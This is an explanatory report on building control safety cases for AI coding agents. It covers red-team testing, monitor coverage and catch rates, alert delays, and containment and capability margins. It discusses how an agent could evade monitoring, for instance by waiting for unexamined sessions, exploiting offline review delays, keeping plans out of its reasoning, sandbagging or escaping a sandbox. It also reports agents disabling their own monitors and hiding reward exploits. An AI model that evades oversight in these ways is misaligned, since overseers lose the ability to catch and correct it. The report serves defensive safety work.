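The red team's private knowledge of the safeguards is an advantage if the model can't obtain it. The agent in the worked example edits the company's internal software, which might include the monitor's code, so the company should check which files the agent can read. Balesni and colleagues recommend keeping the details of control measures secret and preventing copies of the model from sharing what they learn about them. Even then, an agent that is better than the red team at writing code might find a better attack despite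 knowing less about the safeguards.

Repeated tries give the red team an advantage over the model, because the red team can learn from a failed attempt and improve it, while a model that fails will probably get caught. But Balesni and colleagues point out that some control measures replace a suspicious action with a safer one without involving a person, so a model could fail many times before anyone noticed. The company can claim this advantage only if someone investigates blocked attempts promptly.

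The red team also needs time to learn from its failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed. The review examined the model's behaviour rather than testing the safeguards against a red team, but a red team with only a day would face the same difficulty with long tasks.

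A weaker model that the company trusts will help the red team honestly, but may miss attacks that the agent would think of. The agent is potentially the best assistant because it has the abilities the red team is trying to match, but it may sandbag. If the red team relies on the agent to devise attacks, its claim to be competitive depends on how well it elicits the agent's abilities. Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify the claim for models with superhuman planning ability.

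A company could get some direct evidence of its red team's skill by planting weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards and counting how many the red team finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it probably misses about a quarter of weaknesses like those. This test is better at exposing a poor red team than at confirming a good one, because it includes only weaknesses that people thought of, and the agent may find others.

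### How much a run of caught attempts is worth

Red-team tests are far more efficient than counting failures in ordinary sessions because every trial is an attack. The company can estimate the miss rate (the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards) without waiting for the agent to misbehave.

Let the miss rate be p. If n attempts are independent, the probability that the safeguards catch all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

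(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses, 299 attempts support an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, and 2,995 attempts support a bound of 0.1%. One miss in 299 attempts raises the first bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The company in the example needs roughly the larger number. If it suspends the agent as soon as it catches one attempt, the agent gets about one try, so a limit of 0.1% on the outcome requires a miss rate of about 0.1%. A red team could make 2,995 attempts, especially with automated help. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the red team's attempts are a random sample of what the agent would do.

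An agent that can choose its attempt may succeed far more often than the average miss rate suggests. Suppose that one in every 2,000 attempts the red team might make is of a kind that always gets through. The average miss rate is then 0.05%, and the red team has about a 22% chance of making 2,995 attempts without a miss. If that happens, the company will report a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and it will be right about the average. But an agent that knows which kind of attempt works will succeed every time.

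The red team can't solve this problem by making more attempts of the same quality. It has to find the strongest kind of attack it can and repeat it in varied circumstances, since a monitor or a tired reviewer may catch it once and miss it another time. If the safeguards stop 299 independent attacks of that kind, the company can claim a miss rate of at most 1% against them. That limit doesn't apply to stronger kinds of attack that the agent might use and the red team didn't find.

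Attempts that resemble one another also make the count misleading. Suppose the red team makes 3,000 attempts by writing 100 variations on each of 30 ideas. If the safeguards always catch or always miss all the variations on an idea, the red team has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. Statisticians often adjust for milder resemblance by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per idea and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The company can't estimate r from a test without any misses, so it has to justify the value it uses by explaining how the ideas differ.

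Tests of individual safeguards can add to this evidence. Clymer and colleagues note that car manufacturers test single parts as well as whole cars, and use what they know about how a car performs when a part fails. A company with an AI agent can similarly test its monitor, reviewers and shutdown procedure separately, although a clever attack might defeat several of them at once.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

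A reviewer should first ask how many people worked on the attacks, for how long, and with what skills and computing power. The number of attempts is a poor measure of this effort, since a script can produce thousands of similar ones overnight. The reviewer also needs to know how many distinct ideas the red team tried and whether it was still finding new weaknesses when it stopped. If the team stopped because it ran out of time, the company can't argue that the team had tried all its ideas.

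Access matters as much. METR gave Anthropic a checklist that included whether METR could see the model's raw reasoning, whether its access let it elicit performance close to the best Anthropic had seen, and whether the model had ever underperformed deliberately during training. Anthropic's answers needed checking. It first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published its review.

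The reviewer should ask which safeguards the red team attacked. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, three days after issuing it to clarify that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Even if a component works perfectly by itself, its warning may not reach anyone in time.

Red team members should not lose money if they find a serious flaw that delays a release, because that would make them less independent. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them partly according to the flaws they find, choosing people without stock options in the developer, and including outsiders such as government institutes. They also propose a judge who decides whether an attack is fair and whether the results show that the safeguards are good enough. The developer's own safety team can object to an attack but can't dismiss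 it by itself.

The successful attempts are often the most informative part of the record. They show that the red team could find real weaknesses, and a reviewer can judge from them how much skill an attack required. If no attempt succeeded at any stage, the safeguards could be excellent or the red team could be weak, and the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the planted weaknesses, to tell which.

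Finally, the reviewer should check what the company changed after each successful attack and whether it tested the new version with new attacks. Repeating the old ones shows only that the company fixed the flaws it knew about. The count of caught attempts should restart from zero after the last important change to the safeguards. Otherwise, the company would credit the current system with catching 2,995 attacks when it has faced only a few of them.

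## Showing that monitoring covers the model's work and stops it in time

A red team can measure how often the safeguards stop an attack in a test. The result applies to real use only if the monitor watches the agent as closely and people respond as quickly as they did in the test. The company therefore has to make a separate argument about its monitoring, and the figures developers publish usually support only part of that argument.

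According to Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. This is a figure for coverage, the share and kinds of a model's activity that a monitor examines. A control argument needs the catch rate, which is the probability that the safeguards detect a harmful attempt and stop it before it does its damage. For monitoring to stop an attempt, four claims have to be true:

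1. The monitor examines the activity.
2. The monitor recognises the harm.
3. The alert arrives before the damage.
4. A person or an automatic system acts on the alert in time.

The catch rate is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

P(caught) = P(examined) × P(recognised) × P(alert in time) × P(stopped in time)

If the probabilities are 99.9%, 95%, 90% and 95%, the catch rate is about 81%, and raising coverage from 99.9% to 100% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each probability also has to hold for the attack the agent would choose, which may be much harder to catch than an average one.

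### Which sessions go unexamined

To measure coverage, the company in the worked example needs a session count from a source other than the monitor, such as the servers that run the agent, because the monitor can't count sessions it never received. The company should also start marked test sessions through every route its engineers can use and check that each one reaches the monitor.

The company also has to say which activities its coverage percentage includes. OpenAI's 99.9% was for internal coding and did not include its internal cybersecurity tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company later acknowledged that the July break-in at Hugging Face began in those tests, where its misalignment monitors were not running.

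OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. Diario TI reports that by 29 October 2026 the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. It also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by other models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. On 18 November OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. These claims are OpenAI's own. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found gaps in the monitoring that summer and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

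How much a small gap in monitoring matters depends on the information the agent has about it. Suppose the company's monitor examines 99.9% of the 1,000,000 sessions, leaving 1,000 unexamined. Suppose also that the monitor misses 1% of harmful attempts in the sessions it examines, that the engineers reviewing the code miss 5% of the attempts that reach them, and that the two kinds of miss are independent.

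With 99.9% of sessions covered, the risk depends on whether the agent can tell which sessions go unexamined. If it can't, its one attempt has a 0.1% chance of falling in one of them. The share of attempts that get past the monitor rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and the share that also get past the reviewers rises from 0.05% to about 0.055%, which is still below the company's limit of 0.1%. (Without the reviewers, the gap in coverage alone would use up the whole limit.) But if the agent can tell, it can wait for one of the 1,000 unexamined sessions, where it has only the reviewers to fool. It then succeeds 5% of the time, which is fifty times the limit.

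Let x be everything the agent can observe before it acts, and let u(x) be the probability that its session goes unexamined, given x. The control argument depends on the largest value of u(x) among the sessions in which the agent could cause the outcome, because the agent can wait for a session with that value. Average coverage, which is 1 minus the mean of u(x) over all sessions, is therefore the wrong measure.

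An agent might learn of a gap in several ways. The monitor might skip certain kinds of work, and Carlucci and colleagues noted that published accounts of monitoring exclude some categories of code. The monitor might also go down. If sessions arrive at a steady rate, one outage of about two hours in 90 days leaves 0.1% of them unexamined, and the agent may be able to see that the monitor is down during all of those sessions. The agent might also create the gap itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their monitoring during coding work and that others had launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

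If the company can't examine every session, it should examine all those that touch security-critical code and a random sample of the rest, without letting the agent see which sessions were chosen.

NDTV Profit describes four layers of monitoring that OpenAI set out on 29 October. First, lightweight classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads everything the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

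OpenAI uses the 5% sample because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample works best against harm that takes many actions. If the probes miss an agent's misconduct every time, and each occasion has an independent 5% chance of selection, the chance that the reviewer sees none of it falls below 5% after 59 occasions. But if the agent needs to act only once, the reviewer probably won't see it.

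The computing power that monitoring requires is one reason to build it in layers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

### Recognising harm

A monitor can read every line of a harmful change and still fail to flag it. To measure how often this happens, the company needs to plant attacks, as in the red-team tests. In their plan for RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues would test the checks against a specified adversary, measure the share of planted changes stopped before they merge into the shared codebase, and report the miss rate with a confidence interval. They also require a false alarm rate low enough for staff to keep up with.

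This last condition matters because a monitor that flags everything never misses an attack. In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms in 90 days, or 111 a day. If each took half an hour to check, engineers would spend about 55 hours a day checking them. The company would probably make the monitor less sensitive, and the miss rate measured in testing would no longer apply. The company should test the monitor at the setting it will actually use.

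The planted attacks should also include some that can't be detected from any single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which got around restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

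This is encouraging, but it can't provide a catch rate for a safety case, because OpenAI chose the cases from misconduct it already knew about and published no miss rate. OpenAI also noted that the model would not necessarily repeat the same misconduct in a replay.

Some attacks span several sessions, such as the one where a later session uses an earlier session's harmless-looking function to disable a password check. A monitor that reads one session at a time can't recognise such an attack, so Barrett and colleagues call for a separate analysis of how changes combine. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, suggests that current monitors are especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination among agents, agents that edit their own activity logs, and permitted tools put to unintended uses. He also argues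 that a monitor can't detect when an agent has exceeded its authority if nobody has written down what the agent may do. The company's list of permissions is therefore part of the evidence that its monitor can recognise harm.

Human reviewers have a different weakness. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent usually submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently, and being careful doesn't fully prevent this. Barrett and colleagues would withhold the explanation during the first reading, require two reviewers for safety-relevant changes, and bar the engineer who gave the agent the task from reviewing the code.

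Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower problem. As an agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work, so a systematic fault can become part of the standard they use.

### Alerts that come too late

Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, focus mostly on safeguards that work as designed but still fail to prevent harm. They used public documents to model a typical AI company whose staff use a coding agent, and examined it with three methods from safety engineering.

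Anthropic and OpenAI both described their monitoring of agents as offline, meaning that the review happens after a session ends. The monitor's risk score might therefore arrive after reviewers had approved and merged the code. Reviewers would then have based their decision mainly on the engineer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and the company's fixed rules. Even if the monitor correctly identified every harmful change, it could fail to keep those changes out of production.

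Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that this happens at any particular company, and OpenAI has changed its monitoring since they published in June 2026. Their method for studying the delay also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that is trying to evade its monitor. Such an agent makes the delay more worrying for a control argument, because it could time its actions to exploit the delay if it knew about it.

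Whether an alert comes in time depends on how several delays add up:

time to the next check + time to alert + time to decide + time to halt < time from action to damage

OpenAI has published a figure for each delay on the left. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the alert and decision targets.

| Delay | OpenAI's figure | Published in 2026 |
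|---|---|---|
| From an action to the next check, for frontier training and internal Codex use | Until the end of the agent's turn or its next summary of its own work; moving towards at most 30 minutes | October |
| From raising a concern to issuing an alert | 30 minutes (target) | August |
| From the alert to a pause, unless staff establish that it is a false alarm | 30 minutes (target) | August |
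| From a stop instruction to no further model output, for research workloads | At most 35 seconds | November |

If all these figures applied to the same agent and OpenAI had finished moving to 30-minute checks, the total could reach about an hour and a half. Until it finishes, an agent on a long turn may work for longer than that before its first check.

OpenAI's monitoring can be much faster than this. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. In September 2026 the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is good evidence that the process can work in real use, but it is only one incident, and a safety case needs an estimate of the slowest plausible response time as well as the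 typical one.

An hour and a half may be fast enough to prevent some outcomes but far too slow for others. In the worked example, the company has time to remove a harmful change if an attacker would need a day to discover the flaw in it, but almost no time if the change sends out passwords as soon as it runs.

The company doesn't need to depend on a fast alert if it refuses to merge any change until the monitor has examined it. A slow monitor then delays work instead of allowing harm. Barrett and colleagues include the delay before a merge in the evidence they would collect. They also list a weakness that the safety case must address, which is that faulty code discovered only after a merge stays live until someone isolates it. Delaying merges does not help with actions that take effect immediately, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address. The company has to block those actions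 or require approval in advance.

### Acting on the alert

An alert does not stop an agent if the person who receives it is asleep, lacks the authority to intervene or assumes it is another false alarm. OpenAI's August target addresses part of this problem. Help Net Security reports that when an alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By October, some critical alerts could also pause the work automatically.

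Public documents are less clear about who may give the order. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could approve temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but no named holder of the authority to pause or restrict a model. The companies may have assigned this authority internally, but a safety case should still name the people who hold it, including whoever is on duty at night.

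*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI built to carry out stop instructions for its research workloads and announced on 9 November 2026. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job is still authorised before producing any output. The model can produce no output for a job more than 35 seconds after a stop instruction. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, so an agent could not keep running by disabling Control Room.

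The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the underlying research process may keep running after the model stops. A program the agent had already started could then continue to do damage. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system. The company in the worked example would need to show that it can stop both the agent and any programs it started, cancel any passwords the agent obtained, and reverse its changes.

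The best evidence for all this would come from unannounced drills. The company could plant a realistic attack at three in the morning and time how long it takes to stop every process the attack started. It should also check that its staff can keep up with real alerts. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or roughly seven a day. They warn that alert fatigue can lead a company to weaken its monitoring, for example by removing rules that have never caught anything. Removing them is risky because a rule against a rare attack may be necessary even if it catches nothing for years.

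The company also has to test how well it investigates alerts. Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

When a developer sells access to an agent, it must also decide who receives the alerts. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from external use to its own human reviewers. Instead, systems that support it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This is reasonable if the user is honest and the agent is the danger, but a safety case that treats users as possible adversaries can't rely on them to respond.

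### Why the monitor needs its own argument

People can read only a small part of what an agent does, so what they see depends largely on the monitor. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic's April update described two layers of monitoring. The first examines a sample of the model's activity, and the second filters what the first flags before people look at it. People review roughly thirty summaries a week, which would come to fewer than 400 over the 90 days of the worked example.

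If the monitor is an AI model, it might scheme too. It could let the agent's attack through because it shares the agent's goals or has other goals that the attack would serve. The company therefore needs a separate argument that the monitor is trustworthy.

A high score on planted attacks doesn't show that a monitor will report real ones. A scheming monitor could report every attack that looked like a test and ignore a real one, just as a scheming agent could behave well in every honeypot. Human audits have a similar limit. If engineers reread a random 1% of the sessions that the monitor passed (about 10,000 sessions), they would probably discover that a careless monitor was missing things. But if the monitor ignored a single real attack, they would have only a 1% chance of rereading that session.

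Clymer and colleagues suggested that a company could use a monitor that is too weak to scheme. It is harder to argue that the monitors AI companies describe are that weak. OpenAI, for example, said in March that a frontier reasoning model monitors its coding agents.

The company can also rely less on the monitor's honesty by having reviewers check the code. Without them, a 1% chance that the monitor lets everything through puts the risk at ten times the limit. If the reviewers miss 5% of attempts, the total risk is about 0.104%, just over the limit, and a modest improvement in either the reviewers or the evidence about the monitor would bring it under. This works only if the reviewers check code the monitor has approved as carefully as they would without a monitor.

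Barrett and colleagues propose using several tools that detect problems in different ways, and running them where the agent can't change anything. They also want some safety monitoring that does not depend on software. For RobotCorp, this could be a physical device that stops a robot when it moves too fast. The device would work without analyzing the agent's code, and misleading output from the agent or a dishonest monitor could not keep it from stopping a dangerous movement. A company that makes only software has fewer such options, but it can still use simple fixed rules, such as blocking any change to the password system that two people haven't approved.

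### Reasoning as evidence

Monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI can read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Reading the reasoning can help a great deal, because an agent's plan to plant a flaw may be obvious there when the flaw is hard to find in the code. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training and before deployment.

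But a model can learn to leave incriminating plans out of its reasoning. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their training rewards while keeping this out of their reasoning. A model may learn to do this if it receives lower rewards whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in the training data. This removes one incentive to hide misconduct, but training may continue to reward the misconduct that the monitor caught.

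The policy also gives little support to a control argument, which assumes that the agent will hide its plans if it can. The developer would have to show that the agent can't carry out a harmful plan without revealing it in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 failed to avoid mentioning its secret task when it reasoned at length, which is evidence of this kind, but only for that model and similar tasks. A later model might be better at hiding its plans, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

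A company can measure how much its monitor depends on the agent's reasoning by running the same planted attacks with the reasoning visible and with it removed. Suppose the monitor detects 99% of the attacks with the reasoning and 80% without it. The company should use the 80% figure in its safety case unless it can show that the agent is unable to disguise its reasoning. Even 80% may be too high if misleading reasoning can stop the monitor from raising an alert it would have raised with no reasoning visible, so the red team should also test the monitor with false but plausible reasoning.

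In November 2026, OpenAI said that its layers of protection reduce its dependence on each of them, and that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. It also says that alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important as a model gains broader access during deployment. Using several layers is a sensible way to run a deployment, but a control argument has to leave out the contribution from alignment.

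Some of the remaining layers may also depend on the same reasoning. In OpenAI's monitoring system, the AI reviewer and the investigating agent both read the model's transcript, so a convincing false explanation might mislead both. The network logs would still show which outside systems the model had contacted, but not whether a change to the password system contained a deliberate flaw.

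## Showing what the model cannot do inside its limits

All the company's evidence about its monitor assumes that the agent stays where the monitor can see it and can't get around the monitor. The company therefore has to show that the agent can't defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose doing this with proxy tasks, as in an inability argument, but only for one setting, with its particular safeguards, permissions and deployment window.

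Showing that a model can't do something within its limits is easier than showing that it can't do it in any setting, but a change in the setting can make the narrower claim false even if the model stays the same. In the worked example, the company claims that this version of the agent can't get a harmful change to security-critical code past the monitor and the reviewers within 90 days. The agent may be able to write such a change, and it can edit files and request merges, but it can't approve merges. If someone gives it permission to approve its own merges, the company's evidence no longer supports the claim.

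### Containment as a premise

Isolation reduces how much the company has to show. Clymer and colleagues describe it as keeping a model in a sandbox, where it can interact with the world only through a few well-monitored channels. If the agent had open internet access and a login to the production servers, the company would have to show that the agent couldn't misuse either. Without them, the agent has four main ways left to cause harm. It can submit a harmful change for merging, leave something in the code for a later session, mislead an engineer in conversation, or break out of the sandbox.

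Limited permissions help in the same way. An agent that can read only the files its task requires can't study the monitor's code. But limits also make an agent less useful. Without internet access, for example, it can't look up documentation or download a software library. Engineers will ask for exceptions, and each one may add an attack route that the red team has to test.

No permission setting rules out a breakout. The company measured its catch rate inside the sandbox, so the figure doesn't apply to an agent that has escaped. The whole argument therefore depends on containment, and the company needs separate evidence that the sandbox holds.

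When OpenAI tightened its research environments in August 2026, it designed the network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. The model therefore has to defeat at least two barriers. If it has a 2% chance of defeating each and the barriers fail independently, its chance of defeating both is 0.04%, but if both depend on the same faulty software, that chance may be close to 2%.

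OpenAI kept a significant number of research workloads paused until they met the new standard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring during the pause. Pausing is the right response when containment is in doubt, because the other evidence depends on containment.

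### Measuring the margin of safety

A model that fails a dangerous task might have been close to succeeding or nowhere near it. The margin of safety is the gap between what the model can do and what it would need to do to cause the dangerous outcome. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin by testing the model on easier versions of the task and on its subtasks.

The company in the worked example can make the task easier by removing safeguards or giving the agent extra help. Suppose it gets these results, which are invented like the rest of the example:

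| What the agent has to get a marked flaw past | Successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| The monitor, with a copy of the monitor to practise on | 90 |
| The monitor, without practice | 6 |
| The monitor and one reviewer | 0 |
| The monitor and the full review | 0 |

The agent occasionally beats the monitor by itself, so the margin comes from the human review. If the agent had beaten the monitor 200 times without practice, the last two rows could still be zero, but the company would have much less reason to expect them to stay at zero.

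Testing the agent on each part of an attack separately shows which ability it lacks. To succeed, the agent might have to write a flaw that reviewers miss, explain the change convincingly, keep the plan out of its reasoning and choose a good moment. If it manages each of these 10% of the time and the results are independent, it manages all four 0.01% of the time. But if it succeeds at all four in the same easy cases, the figure could be as high as 10%. The company can safely say only that the agent is no more likely to complete the whole attack than its hardest part, provided that every successful attack requires that part.

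Developers can also express a margin in time. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and the easiest successful attack would take an expert 64 hours. If horizons double every four months, models will reach 64 hours in 16 months.

That sounds comfortable, but a 50% chance of success is far above any sensible limit. As a rough model, suppose the odds of success fall in proportion to the length of the task. For a model with horizon h, the chance of completing a task of length t is then:

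P(success) = h / (h + t)

The model with a 4-hour horizon would succeed at the 64-hour attack about 6% of the time. For its chance to fall to the company's limit of 0.1%, the attack would have to take an expert about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Nobody has checked the formula at such low rates, and an attack on a watched system differs from an ordinary task. Still, the risk clearly isn't negligible just because the attack is 16 times longer than the model's time horizon.

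The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the chance of success in the example anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

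Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer who reports a tenfold margin should state the time horizon it starts from.

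### How a margin gets used up

A margin measured before deployment can shrink even if nobody replaces the model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't develop a biological weapon until further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors lets it infer the missing steps. New scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages, can also shrink the margin, even without any training.

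An agent with no memory between sessions has to guess what the monitor will flag. If the company lets it keep notes, it can record which changes the monitor flagged and try something different next time. The company should therefore repeat the tests in the table with memory switched on before giving the deployed agent memory.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for such changes. It includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and another for gains from further training with 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once the buffers are used up, the developer has to write a new safety case. This rule is workable for training because a developer can measure computing power, but it is harder to apply to scaffolding, where one good idea could use up the whole year's buffer.

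The company's own changes can also reduce the margin. If it cuts false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, the agent needs less skill to evade it.

A successor model needs its own tests, and successors now arrive quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in a November 2026 report that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the central estimate, progress that once took a year would take about six months. METR also identified three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, so a developer with a 90-day safety case might have a stronger model available before the 90 days are over.

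### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Time horizons have become less useful as upper limits. In May 2026 METR said that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Estimates can also depend heavily on the tasks used. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A company may not find a figure for its own model, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases.

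Some of the new results favour the developer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Misleading a reviewer over several weeks probably requires similar judgement. Breaking out of a sandbox is closer to coding, because the agent can try something and see at once whether it worked. The margin may therefore be larger for human review than for containment.

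Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports him. By October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. These figures roughly fit the formula above with a three-hour horizon, which still gives a 64-hour attack a success rate of about 4%, forty times the company's limit. Success also varied by kind of work, from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs, and an agent that chooses its own attack can choose the kind of work it does best.

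AISI's tests of hacking ability are more directly relevant to containment. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

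One model's 100% failure rate therefore did not predict how its successors would do. A developer with only that score would have known that GPT-5.6 Sol had some margin, but not how much.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models skip a stage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

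A company can no longer rely on a hardened network alone, but it can still argue that its monitor would catch an agent attacking the network, if it can show that the monitor recognises such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a monitor that checked every 30 minutes would have had about 30 chances to detect the attack. It would have had ten even in the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's router mistake shows that a boundary designed with expert help may still not work as intended, so a company should test the containment it has built as well as review the design.

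OpenAI's own assessment points the same way. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems.
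- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Sandboxes for AI agents also run on complex software, so a developer can't rule out that a model at this level could escape one.

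Several limits that earlier arguments relied on have therefore gone. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues wrote that models seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes, including by escaping to an unmonitored server, and that GPT-4 appeared far from being able to copy out its own weights. Anthropic wrote the same year that the cleanest argument for the safety of current models was probably their lack of capability. In 2025 METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, posed little risk of automating AI research or of spreading copies of itself. These judgements may still be right about those models, but a developer can't reuse them for a model like Astra. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

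### Where the argument stops working

Clymer and colleagues expect control arguments to fail at some level of capability, either because models beat even the best practical safeguards in tests or because the developer can no longer show that its red team is competitive with the model. The second could happen because a model that produces superhuman work might also produce superhuman plans for evasion.

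A red team can see when its own attacks succeed, but it may miss a failure if the model knows of an attack the team never tries. Good test results therefore become less reassuring as the model's abilities surpass those of the people testing it.

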